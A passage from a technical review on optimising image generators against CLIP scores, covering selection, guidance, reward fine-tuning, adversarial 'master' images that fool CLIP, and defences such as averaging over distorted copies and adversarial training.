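Mroueh also showed that no method can raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, as long as extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. At 4.5 nats the limit is 3.0, and best-of-256 selection reaches 2.8, so a method that gains much more must move further from the original generator. Extreme scores may be more common than that, but even then the gain from selection grows only as a power of ln n, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

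People can see the benefit of selecting images with CLIP, at least for prompt matching. Nichol and colleagues had judges compare their model, GLIDE, with DALL-E. On caption matching, GLIDE won 80% of the comparisons without selection and 69% when CLIP picked DALL-E's best images. On realism, GLIDE won 84% without selection and 87% with it, so selection did not make DALL-E's images look more real, as one would expect from a score with no term for realism.

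### Rewriting the prompt

A program can also rewrite the prompt and leave the generator unchanged. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, built Promptist, a small language model that turns a user's prompt into one that Stable Diffusion handles better. It appended "digital Art", other style words and the name of a popular fantasy artist to the prompt "A rabbit is wearing a space suit".

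The team first trained the model on 360,000 pairs of plain and polished prompts. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out many outputs and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. For each rewritten prompt, Stable Diffusion made three images, and the reward added two scores. One was the gain in a predicted aesthetic rating. The other was

relevance = min(20 × cos − 5.6, 0),

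where cos is the CLIP score of the new image against the user's original prompt. Using the original wording stops the model from earning relevance by changing the subject. The relevance term reaches its maximum of zero at a cosine of 0.28, so there is no reward for pushing CLIP any higher.

On prompts from real users, the average aesthetic rating rose from 5.47 to 6.26, while the CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The lower CLIP score reduced the reward by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 points, less than the 0.79 points gained from aesthetics. Human raters, who judged looks rather than fidelity to the prompt, also preferred the new images. The team noticed that very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, so it varied the permitted length during training.

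The generator itself is unaltered, so the results stay fairly natural, but the prompt can move the output to styles that the user's own words would rarely produce.

### Searching over latents, strokes and pixels

Selection and prompt search need only the value of the score. Since CLIP is a neural network, a program can also compute the score's gradient, which gives, for every number in the picture, how fast the score would change if that number changed. If the generator is a neural network too, the calculation can continue back through it to its input. The search then repeats one small step:

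z ← z + η × (gradient of cos(f(G(z)), g(c)) with respect to z).

Here z is the latent vector, G(z) is the image generated from it, f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, c is the prompt, and η is the step size. The Big Sleep optimised BigGAN's latent vector this way, and VQGAN-CLIP optimised VQGAN's internal codes. The generator keeps the image natural because most of its inputs produce images that resemble its training data. This protection weakens if the search pushes z to values that the generator rarely or never received in training.

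An image can be optimised for CLIP score without a generator. In *CLIPDraw* (2022), Frans, Soros and Witkowski started from 256 random curves on a white background and adjusted their positions, thickness and colours for 250 steps. At each step, the program made eight copies of the drawing, randomly cropped and tilted each one, and adjusted the curves to raise the copies' combined CLIP score. They compared these drawings with BigGAN and VQGAN images made for the same seven prompts, scoring each image by its average cosine similarity to the prompt over 64 distorted copies. The curve drawings averaged 0.43, the VQGAN images 0.40 and the BigGAN images 0.33.

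The looser search thus reached the highest scores. The drawing for "Watercolor of a firetruck", for example, reached 0.507, whereas the photograph-caption pairs that Hessel and colleagues scored seldom passed 0.4. The drawings were recognisable but often showed the requested subject several times, like the crammed beach scene that an ideal CLIP would overrate.

Both the curves and the random distortions kept the drawings readable. A few hundred strokes have to form outlines and can't easily produce fine texture. When Frans and colleagues left out the distortions, the drawings still scored high when undistorted, but they looked like nonsense to people and averaged only 0.25 across distorted copies. The team also optimised raw pixels with the distortions in place, and got interesting textures but no coherent shapes. The published scores for that test are identical to three decimals for five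 of the seven prompts, which looks like a copying error, so the visual comparison is more useful.

Newer versions of the search adjust the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, used one such method, ReNO, with a model that turns noise into an image in a single step. ReNO takes 50 gradient steps towards higher reward, and subtracts a penalty when the noise drifts into regions that may give bad images. The team checked the results with GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector finds, counts and locates the objects and a CLIP model judges their colours:

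| GenEval test | No search | Search for a higher CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects both present | 66% | 82% |
| Right number of objects | 45% | 59% |
| Right colour on each object | 20% | 27% |
| Right relative position | 9% | 11% |

The detector measured the gains in the presence, number and position of objects, so those gains don't depend on CLIP's judgement. The colour gain is weaker evidence, because a CLIP model both guided the search and judged the colours. The detector-measured gains were larger for changes that affect CLIP's score more. Adding a missing object clearly raises the score, but moving an object from left to right hardly affects it. Time per image rose from 0.12 seconds to about 12 seconds. Becker and colleagues cut that to about 9 seconds with a version of CLIP that scores the diffusion model's compressed images directly.

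### Steering each denoising step

CLIP guidance changes the path that a diffusion model takes from noise to picture. At each step, the model computes an average, μ, for the slightly cleaner next image, along with a variance, Σ, and draws the next image from a normal distribution with those values. Guidance shifts the average in the direction that raises the score. In the notation of Nichol and colleagues,

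μ̂(xₜ | c) = μ(xₜ | c) + s × Σ(xₜ | c) × ∇ₓₜ ( f(xₜ) · g(c) ).

Here xₜ is the unfinished image at step t, and the last factor is the gradient of the dot product of the image and text vectors. The guidance scale s sets how strongly this gradient shifts the image, and the shift is also larger where the variance is larger.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, gives the derivation for any model that predicts a label or text from an image:

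∇ ln p(x | c) = ∇ ln p(x) + ∇ ln p(c | x).

A diffusion model that ignores the prompt supplies the first term on the right, which measures how common such a picture is. An ideal CLIP would supply the second term, because its scaled score equals ln p(c | x) plus terms that don't depend on the picture. Guidance therefore adds the realism term that the CLIP score lacks.

Users raise the guidance scale s to give the prompt more weight. The process is then meant to produce pictures with probability proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)ˢ. The crammed beach picture is twice as likely to carry the caption as an ordinary photograph but a million times rarer. At s = 1, the ordinary photograph is still 500,000 times as likely to come out. At s = 20, the caption's factor is 2²⁰, or about a million, so the two are equally likely. Strong guidance can therefore offset the realism term, p(x), even if both models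 are perfect.

CLIP is also unreliable on half-finished images. Early in a run, xₜ is nearly all noise. The public CLIP wasn't trained on how its score should respond to small changes in noise, so the gradient may have little to do with the prompt. Early steps also set the broad layout, so a misleading gradient at that stage affects everything that follows.

Crowson's 2021 program worked around this with random distortions and extra loss terms. Another option is to have CLIP score the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image from xₜ. But early predictions are blurry, as Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) point out in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, so CLIP is still scoring images unlike those it was trained on. Nichol and colleagues' CLIP needs neither workaround because it was trained on noisy images and also receives the noise level. In side-by-side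 samples, a simpler program built on it matched or beat Crowson's.

Dieleman describes a more general problem that training on noise does not solve. Most of the detail in a picture is irrelevant to its caption, so a model can predict the caption well while its gradient with respect to that detail is arbitrary, or even adversarial.

Classifier-free guidance avoids a separate scorer altogether. Nichol and colleagues fine-tuned their diffusion model with 20% of the captions blanked out, so that it could predict the noise ε in an image with or without a prompt. At each step, the sampler makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

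ε̂ = ε(xₜ | no prompt) + s × ( ε(xₜ | c) − ε(xₜ | no prompt) ).

If the prediction for one pixel is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.35. The difference between the predictions replaces ∇ ln p(c | x), but it comes from a model that had to account for the whole image. Dieleman argues that this makes the direction much more reliable. The method needs two predictions per step and makes the images less varied. This kind of guidance doesn't use CLIP's score, so it cannot exploit that score, and human judges preferred its results in the GLIDE comparison.

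### Retraining the generator

Fine-tuning adjusts the generator's weights, θ, to raise the average reward over many prompts. After training, generating each image takes no more compute than before.

One approach sends the gradient through the scorer and back into the generator. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, generates an image in 50 steps, scores it, and works out how each weight should change to raise the score. Doing this for a full run takes a lot of memory, so the team trained only a small set of added weights and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. They also found that gradients could grow out of control on their way back through 50 steps, and that following them through only the last step worked better for the computing time spent. Every step uses the same network, so weight changes based on the last step still alter the whole run.

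Clark and colleagues added a refinement called DRaFT-LV, which needs little extra computation. It adds fresh noise to copies of the finished image, removes the noise and averages the resulting gradients. Using two copies made training about twice as efficient. An older method, ReFL, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image and scores that prediction. AlignProp, another method from 2023, also sends the scorer's gradient back through the sampling steps.

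The scorer need not supply gradients at all. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision. The diffusion model draws every step from a normal distribution, so the program can compute exactly how likely each decision was. DDPO generates a batch of images, scores them, and changes the weights in the direction

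average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇_θ ln p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ],

where r is the reward for the finished image x₀. Each step in a run becomes more likely in proportion to the final reward. In practice the program first subtracts the average reward, so steps that led to below-average images become less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

DDPO needs only the reward's value, so it can optimise rewards that have no usable gradient. Black and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, and the model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. When they rewarded a predicted aesthetic rating, the model's outputs changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. They left for later work the question of when such optimisation goes too far.

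Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO combine DDPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of images and replaces each reward with

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

This adjustment puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it can also magnify tiny differences. If four images have CLIP scores of 0.300, 0.302, 0.304 and 0.306, their adjusted rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The rewards would be the same if the scores were ten times as far apart. CLIP is least reliable when it ranks near-equal candidates, so much of this training signal may be error. *GARDO* (2025) mentions a variant that compares images in pairs to avoid such illusory advantages, but it takes considerably more computation.

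| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient? | What is optimised | How far results can move from the original generator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | No | The choice among n images | At most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats | n images per result |
| Prompt search | No | The wording of the prompt | To anything the generator makes for some prompt | One training run, then a short rewrite per prompt |
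| Search over latents or noise | Yes | The generator's input | To anything the generator can make, including from very unlikely inputs | Tens to hundreds of steps per image |
| Search over strokes or pixels | Yes | The picture itself | No generator holds the result back | One to two minutes per image for CLIPDraw |
| CLIP guidance | Yes | Each denoising step | Further as s grows, with no fixed limit | An extra scorer calculation at each step |
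| DRaFT, ReFL, AlignProp | Yes | The generator's weights | No fixed limit unless training adds one | One training run, then nothing extra |
| DDPO and GRPO variants | No | The generator's weights | No fixed limit unless training adds one | One training run, usually with many more scored images |

### Does access to gradients make gaming easier?

A rough calculation shows why following CLIP's gradient might raise the score far more than random trials do. CLIP takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a tiny fixed amount raises the score by *a* in one direction and lowers it by *a* in the other. A program with the gradient can move every number the right way and gain 150,528*a*. A random change moves about half of them the wrong way, so its effect averages zero, with a standard deviation of √150,528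 × *a*, or about 388*a*. Even the best of 256 random changes would gain only about 1,100*a*, less than 1% as much. Real scores don't respond this simply, and fine-tuning can't set each pixel separately. Still, the gradient makes it easy to find many tiny changes that add up, which random trials would almost never find.

The main experimental support comes from *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, in which Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 in several ways on 1.5 million prompts, using 128 high-end processors. The reward was ImageReward, a scorer built from human ratings. Human raters then compared the resulting models' images for 400 prompts.

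| Method | Uses gradient? | ImageReward (0.17 before training) | Training time | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (their own) | No | 0.845 | 12.1 hours | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 33.8 hours | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 8.4 hours | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 6.9 hours | 4 |
| RAFT (retraining on its own best images) | No | 0.338 | 5.5 hours, then diverged | 5 |

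ReFL had by far the highest reward, but people ranked it fourth. Zhang and colleagues found that ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed images with fine-grained noise. ReFL may have ranked low because it pushed the reward further than the other methods did, but that can't explain why DRaFT ranked below the policy gradient, since the two reached nearly the same reward. Another possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues' own method also kept training on ordinary images to prevent overoptimisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

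*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces gaming under DRaFT-LV to places where small changes to the input change the reward abruptly. Fine-tuning with ordinary gradients raised the targeted score but worsened other measures and visual quality. Gradients from a smoothed version of the same scorer improved all of the measures, so changing the gradient was enough to reduce the gaming.

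Withholding the scorer's gradient does not prevent gaming. DDPO uses no gradient from its scorer, yet a generator trained with it on a counting task learned to write something like the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator by reinforcement learning with three rewards and one combination. Every version produced distorted or duplicated objects while its own reward rose. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that gaming is typically worse with rewards such as GenEval than with scorers of human preference. A GenEval reward comes mainly from an object detector's output, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes that gradient methods can't use rewards of this kind, so some of the worst gaming occurs where no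 gradient is available.

In theory, too, both kinds of training should lead to gaming, because the average reward is highest when the generator makes only its top-scoring images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this collapse onto a few images "reward hacking" and proves that it is inevitable if nothing restrains the optimisation. Clark and colleagues saw this with DRaFT, whose images improved at first and then became nearly identical.

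Using the reward's gradient probably matters most for the speed of optimisation and the type of fault it produces. Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT than with DDPO, so a run of the same length can go much further past the point where optimisation is useful. Gradients also favour faint texture and noise, which random trials rarely produce. Trial and error finds larger shortcuts, such as a missing background or a written number, because these appear in the sampled images and earn a visibly higher reward. A fair test would compare both kinds of method at the same reward and under the same restraints, which Zhang and colleagues only partly did.

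### Methods in use in 2026

Research on optimising image generators in 2026 centres on fine-tuning, mostly with policy gradients. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) describes three current groups of methods. ReFL and DRaFT use gradients through the scorer, while DDPO and its GRPO successors work without them. The third group reweights the ordinary diffusion training loss instead of treating denoising as a series of decisions. Diffusion-DPO learns directly from pairs of images that people have ranked, so it needs no scorer during training.

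Classifier-free guidance has largely replaced plain CLIP guidance, but CLIP scores remain in use. DanceGRPO trains on scores from both CLIP and a human-preference scorer, and *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) lists CLIP-based consistency among the standard rewards. Researchers also use CLIP to choose among finished images.

Current work on policy gradients examines how a single score for the finished picture affects all the steps that led to it. *Do Less, Achieve More* links unstable training to the lack of feedback on intermediate steps. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes gaming to applying the same reward to every step, although early and late steps serve different purposes. It argues that this encourages shortcuts, such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns, that raise the reward without improving the picture.

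## Pixel changes that raise the score without improving the match

A search that follows CLIP's gradient can find adversarial images, which CLIP scores very differently than people would. In the simplest case, the program starts from a photograph and changes every pixel so slightly that the picture looks the same, but its score against an unrelated text rises sharply. A program that controls a generator instead of the pixels can also raise the score without improving a poor match.

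### How small changes add up

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to the i-th of the image's 150,528 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a small change δᵢ to each value gives a new score of approximately

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ.

Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. Each term is largest when δᵢ is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative, so the greatest possible gain is about

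ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

The limit ε applies to each value separately, but the sum has 150,528 terms. One brightness level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, a change people can't see. For changes of that size to raise the score by 0.1, the absolute gradients have to add up to 25.5, an average of about 0.00017 per value. At that rate, turning a single value from fully dark to fully bright would move the score by only 0.00017. But a gain of 0.1 is a quarter of the range in which real scores fall, and it multiplies the odds of a match by about 22,000.

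Random noise as strong as an optimized pixel change barely affects the score, because the effects of the noise on individual pixels mostly cancel out. A scorer can therefore give stable scores to grainy or compressed photographs and still fail when a program searches for pixel changes that raise the score.

Training does little to remove CLIP's sensitivity to these pixel changes, because web images almost never contain the exact pattern that a search for higher scores would find.

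Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect in *FuseDream* with the fast gradient sign method, which makes the change described above by computing the gradient once and moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score. Starting from a natural photograph, they got an image that looked almost identical but had a much higher CLIP score. They showed only one picture, but the arithmetic suggests the result should be easy to repeat.

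### A dog that scores as a cat

Searching through a generator can still produce a false gain, even though the generator can't set each pixel freely. Liu and colleagues showed this with BigGAN, the generator behind The Big Sleep. They started from a latent vector that produced a dog and adjusted it to raise the score for "a photo of a cat". The score rose, but the image still showed a dog, with only slight changes in colour. This happened even though the team had kept the random part of the vector within the limits that BigGAN users normally set to keep images looking natural.

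Turning an image of a dog into one of a cat probably means passing through images that show neither, and the CLIP score for a cat prompt may drop along the way. Small pixel changes to the dog image raise the score immediately, so a gradient search follows those and gets stuck near the original image.

A larger test by the same team used 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each picture, a scorer had to pick the right caption out of 100, the other 99 being random. The team ran the test with CLIP and with an older retrieval model:

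| Pictures | Right caption picked by CLIP | Right caption picked by the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| The Big Sleep, which searches for a high CLIP score | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| DM-GAN, trained to do well with the older model | 65.5% | 91.9% |

Each scorer did better on the pictures optimised for it than on real photographs, while the other scorer did worse on them. The older model may have had trouble with The Big Sleep's painterly style, so adversarial patterns may not account for all of its low figure. But a real photograph shows what its caption describes, so a generator that beats photographs on one scorer and falls far behind them on another has probably learned to raise the first score without improving the match.

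### One image that outscores ten paintings

An adversarial image can fool CLIP about many texts at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that CLIP would rate above ten famous paintings on the paintings' own titles, such as "The Scream" by Edvard Munch. The search minimised

L(x) = −minₖ s(x, cₖ),

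where c₁ to c₁₀ are the ten titles with their artists. This raises whichever score is currently lowest, so the search can't settle for an image that fits a few titles very well and ignores the rest.

The team tried three kinds of search. The first adjusted raw pixels from a random start. The second altered an existing picture, changing each pixel value by at most 15 out of 255 brightness levels. The third evolved a list of 7,056 numbers, which Stable Diffusion's image decoder turned into a picture. It used only the resulting scores, without gradients.

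| Image | Effort | Scores against the ten titles |
|---|---|---|
| Each painting with its own title | – | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | – | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Pixels from a random start | 1,000 gradient steps | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Altered existing picture | 1,000 gradient steps | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Evolved without gradients | 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates | 0.32 to 0.38 |

Both gradient searches scored far higher than every painting. The search without gradients tried more than half a million candidates and scored much lower, but it still beat nine of the paintings and tied with *Las Meninas* to two decimal places. Keeping the scorer's gradient secret therefore makes these images harder to find but doesn't prevent people from finding them.

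One image can match ten unrelated titles because true matches score so low. If the ten text vectors were at right angles to one another, an image vector pointing in their average direction would have a cosine of 1/√10 = 0.32 with each of them, about what a painting gets with its own title. If every pair of texts had a cosine of 0.2, the figure would be √((1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10) = 0.53. Ordinary pictures don't have vectors like this because of the modality gap. Freiberger and colleagues blame the gap for the problem, because a search that isn't restricted to natural pictures can cross it and get closer to the texts than any real picture does.

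The team repeated the experiment with 25 object classes from ImageNet. The images from the two gradient searches outscored more than 99.7% of the real photographs in those classes on the photographs' own labels, and the evolved image outscored 97.9%. In the other 975 classes, which the searches had not targeted, the three images outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs. Related meanings seem to explain much of this, since an image made for half of the subtypes of "dog" scored almost as well on the other half. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer image-text models trained with related methods, were also vulnerable.

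The changes to these images are visible. The second search worked poorly when the team limited it to changes of 10 brightness levels or fewer, and at 15 levels a viewer can see unnatural patterns. Raising ten scores at once apparently requires larger changes than raising one. The patterns also cover the whole picture, so blurring any one region lowered the scores by 0.1 to 0.2, far more than blurring part of a real painting usually did.

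People who generate images rarely want ten subjects at once, but the experiment shows how far a score can rise above that of a real match. A painting reaches at most about 0.3, while a search can reach 0.55, so maximising the score strongly favours images that are not real matches. Freiberger and colleagues were more concerned with image search engines, where someone could upload one such picture to push an advertisement to the top of many searches or to bury other results. Writers on Goodhart's law call this deliberate exploitation adversarial Goodhart.

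### The GLIDE experiment

None of these tests shows how often the problem arises when someone uses CLIP to guide a good diffusion model. The GLIDE comparison comes closest. Nichol and colleagues generated pictures for COCO captions at many strengths of CLIP guidance and of classifier-free guidance, and plotted several automatic measures against one another. One was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better.

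Classifier-free guidance gave the best available trade-off on measures of realism and variety at nearly every guidance strength. CLIP guidance gave the better trade-off only between CLIP score and FID, so CLIP's own score was the only automatic measure that favoured it.

For the human comparison, the strengths that judges had liked best were 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. The team collected 1,000 comparisons for realism and 1,000 for caption match, and counted a tie as half a win for each side. The full Elo scores were:

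| Type of guidance | Elo for caption match | Elo for realism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

An Elo lead of d points corresponds to winning a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of direct comparisons. CLIP guidance therefore beats no guidance in about 69% of comparisons on caption match, but only 52% on realism.

Using CLIP to choose among finished pictures also helped. When it was used to select DALL-E's images, GLIDE's share of wins against DALL-E on caption match fell from 80% to 69%, and from 83% to 71% with DALL-E at a more random setting. This selection raised DALL-E's Elo score on caption match by 100 to 120 points, slightly less than the 136 points that CLIP guidance added to GLIDE's. The two gains are only roughly comparable because they come from different generators, but both show that moderate optimisation of the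 CLIP score can improve the match that people see.

It is harder to tell whether the guidance was finding adversarial images, as the team suspected, partly because one CLIP model guided the generation and another scored the results. The evaluation used the public ViT-B/16, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The guide was a larger network that the team had trained on noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels, cut into patches of 4 by 4. The two did not share weights, so a pattern that fooled the guide would also have had to fool the evaluator to raise the score. That is plausible, because both were trained with the same type of loss and half of the guide's initial training data came from CLIP's original dataset.

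Two models trained in the same way may also share ordinary weaknesses, such as overrating pictures that repeat the subject or ignoring which colour belongs to which object. CLIP guidance could raise the evaluator's score by exploiting those weaknesses, without any hidden pattern. The measurements don't rule this out, partly because the team computed the CLIP scores at 64 by 64 pixels, whereas judges saw versions that a second diffusion model had enlarged to 256 by 256. The enlargement adds fine detail and may wipe out faint patterns. The experiment is strong evidence that the CLIP score overstated the benefit of CLIP guidance, but weaker evidence that adversarial patterns were the reason.

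### A higher score without the sunglasses

The problem persists with newer generators. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits pictures with the help of Stable Diffusion 3. For each picture, it trains a small network that edits it to raise a chosen score while staying close to the original. In one test, the request was to add sunglasses, and the score was the cosine similarity from a large public version of CLIP. Optimisation raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared.

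The team then replaced the CLIP score with what it calls an editing term. This method adds noise to the current picture and runs Stable Diffusion 3 on it twice, once with a description of the original and once with a description of the desired picture. The difference between the two predictions shows how to change the picture, much as in classifier-free guidance. The result had clearly visible sunglasses but a CLIP score of only 0.271. In a choice between the two results for this request, CLIP's scores would translate into odds of e^8.5, or about 4,900 to 1, in favour of the one without sunglasses.

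This is a single example, but anyone can check whether a face is wearing sunglasses. The averages over 300 face edits are more mixed. Optimising the CLIP score with the new method raised it to 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the best of six other methods. The edits also got the best rating from ImageReward, the scorer built from human ratings, so some of the gain was probably real. But they came second to last on HPSv2, another scorer of human preference.

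The amount of noise also affected how well the editing term worked. When Zhou and colleagues tried to put sunglasses on a puppy, low noise tended to produce small local flaws and no sunglasses, while fairly high noise produced a clear pair. This is probably because heavy noise hides fine patterns, so only changes to larger shapes can affect the predictions.

### Averaging over distorted copies

If an adversarial pattern depends on exact pixel values, disturbing those values should break it. Liu and colleagues built a repair on this idea and called it AugCLIP. It replaces the score of the picture with the average score of randomly altered copies:

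AugCLIP(text, image) = average of s(text, altered copy).

One defence is to average the score over copies of the picture that have been shifted, resized, recoloured or had a patch cut out. A pattern then has to raise the score on most of the copies, and a pattern tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels usually won't. A picture of a cat, by contrast, still shows a cat after a small shift. Averaging also smooths the score, so small changes to the picture no longer cause such large jumps.

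The repair succeeded in both demonstrations. The one-step attack no longer worked against the averaged score, and the search that had left the dog unchanged soon turned it into a white cat. Raising the averaged score also raised the plain CLIP score by a similar amount, so users who switch to averaging give up little of the plain score. The reverse did not hold when the plain score was raised directly.

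Scoring several copies of the image with CLIP at each step takes more computing time. CLIPDraw's eight copies, for example, require about eight times as much computation in the image encoder. A full FuseDream run took about three minutes on a consumer graphics card, although more than half of that time was spent scoring 10,000 random starting points to find good ones.

In the caption test on COCO, CLIP picked the right caption for up to 98.5% of FuseDream's pictures, and the older retrieval model did so for about 66%. The older model's figure is far above its 28.8% for The Big Sleep and close to its figure for real photographs. FuseDream also searched from better starting points, so the improvement can't be credited to averaging alone. CLIP's figure for FuseDream is well above its 82.8% for photographs, which suggests that CLIP still scored the optimised pictures somewhat too highly.

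Averaging the score over distorted copies of an image cannot correct a mistake that survives the distortions. Given the prompt "a dog near a boat", FuseDream generated a boat with a sail that looked like a dog. When the prompt was for a butterfly near a boat, it left out the boat. These mistakes remain when the pictures are shifted or resized, and a score that depends little on composition will be high for the altered copies too. FuseDream handled such prompts separately, by generating a foreground and a background and blending them.

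### Blocking the images that a search has already found

Freiberger and colleagues tried to protect CLIP from their own master images. One method narrowed the modality gap. They computed the average image and text vectors for ImageNet, then moved all image and text vectors towards each other by a quarter of the difference between the two averages. They chose that amount to preserve as much of the model's normal accuracy as possible.

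Adjusting the scorer weakened the attack but did not stop it. Images that had outscored 98% or more of the photographs in their 25 target classes now outscored only 1 to 3%. But when the team ran its searches again on the adjusted scorer, the new images outscored 39 to 63% of the photographs.

A second method retrained CLIP to match random noise and master images with a special label for unnatural pictures. The existing master images lost their high scores, but a new one made after retraining scored about as well as the average real photograph.

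For image generation, only the figures for new images matter, because an optimiser makes each image from scratch against the current scorer. It doesn't help that the scorer now rejects images from an earlier search.

The team also trained a classifier to recognise altered pictures, and it classified 99% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. An image search engine could use such a filter on uploads, but it would have to run a second model. The test pictures were also made by the same procedure as the training pictures. If a generator had to satisfy both CLIP and the filter, it could search for pictures that fool both.

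### Training the encoder on altered pictures

A more thorough repair changes how the image encoder responds to pixels. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, fine-tuned CLIP with adversarial training, which has two parts for every batch. The program first searches for a small change to each image that lowers its similarity to its own caption. It then adjusts the encoder so that the altered images match their captions again. In symbols, the encoder's weights θ solve

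min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.5 of loss(image + δ, caption) ].

The limit of 1.5 applies to the length of the whole change. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 values, alters each value by 1.5 / √150,528 = 0.0039, or about one brightness level. Ganz and Elad kept the limit this small because stronger attacks during training could have damaged what CLIP had already learned.

This training weakens the encoder's response to patterns that tiny changes can create. Features that take larger, more coherent changes, such as the outline of a head, still affect the score, so the gradient starts to look like what the text names. When Ganz and Elad plotted the plain model's gradients for words such as "dog" and "cat", they saw meaningless noise with a blocky pattern from the patches, while the fine-tuned model's gradients contained recognisable shapes. Researchers call these perceptually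 aligned gradients, and had already found them in image classifiers that resist adversarial changes.

To measure the benefit, Ganz and Elad ran CLIPDraw on 100 prompts with each version of CLIP, both with and without distorted copies. They then used two CLIP-type models that had not been used to make the drawings to pick the prompt for each drawing out of the 100. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

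| Model guiding the drawing | Distorted copies? | Prompt picked by the first judge (ViT-H/14) | Prompt picked by the second judge (ConvNeXt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | No | 1% | 2% |
| CLIPAG | No | 32% | 19% |
| Plain CLIP | Yes | 70% | 31% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 72% | 52% |

Without any repair, the other models could infer almost nothing about the prompts from the drawings. Distorted copies helped more than adversarial training, and combining the two worked best. Adding adversarial training to the distorted copies produced a gain of 2 percentage points on one judge model and 21 on the other. Both judges are related to CLIP and may share some of its weaknesses, as in the GLIDE experiment. The test included no human ratings.

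The fine-tuned model can also make pictures without a generator. The program starts from a blurry arrangement of colours and adjusts the pixels for 1,000 steps, again using distorted copies. The results are recognisable scenes, unlike those from plain CLIP. On 100 COCO captions, their average score from a separate CLIP-type model was 36.8, compared with 34.3 for VQGAN guided by CLIPAG and 33.4 for VQGAN guided by plain CLIP.

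The freer search got higher scores, but its pictures were no more realistic. Over 30,000 captions, the generator-free pictures had a worse FID than GLIDE's (42.3 versus 12.2). They were often cartoonish even when the prompt described an ordinary scene. Some also had words from the prompt written in them, such as "fiesta", "town" and "tower". Adversarial training doesn't remove this shortcut, because it protects against small pixel changes and large letters are not a small change.

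Training CLIPAG takes extra computation because each weight update needs five extra gradient steps to find the harmful changes. The fine-tuning ran on eight data-centre graphics cards. Once trained, CLIPAG is as fast as plain CLIP. Its protection is limited to changes like those in training. The pixel values of the master image made from an existing picture could each differ from the original by up to 15 brightness levels, so training against an average change of one level does not guarantee protection against it.

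### Training the encoder on its own overrated pictures

CLIPAG's adversarial training corrects pictures that match their captions but score too low, whereas the problem in image generation is pictures that score too high. A follow-up paper, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2025), introduces CLIP-JEM, which keeps the adversarial training and adds a component that deals directly with overrated pictures.

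During training, the program starts from random pixels and follows the model's gradient towards a high score for a caption. It then trains the model to score the resulting picture low and the real photograph for that caption high. As the model learns to reject these pictures, the search has to find new ones, whereas blocking a fixed set of master images uses the same counterexamples throughout.

The method also changes what an ideal score would mean. CLIP-JEM treats the cosine as a measure of how likely a picture and a text are to occur together:

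p(image, text) = exp(cos) / Z,

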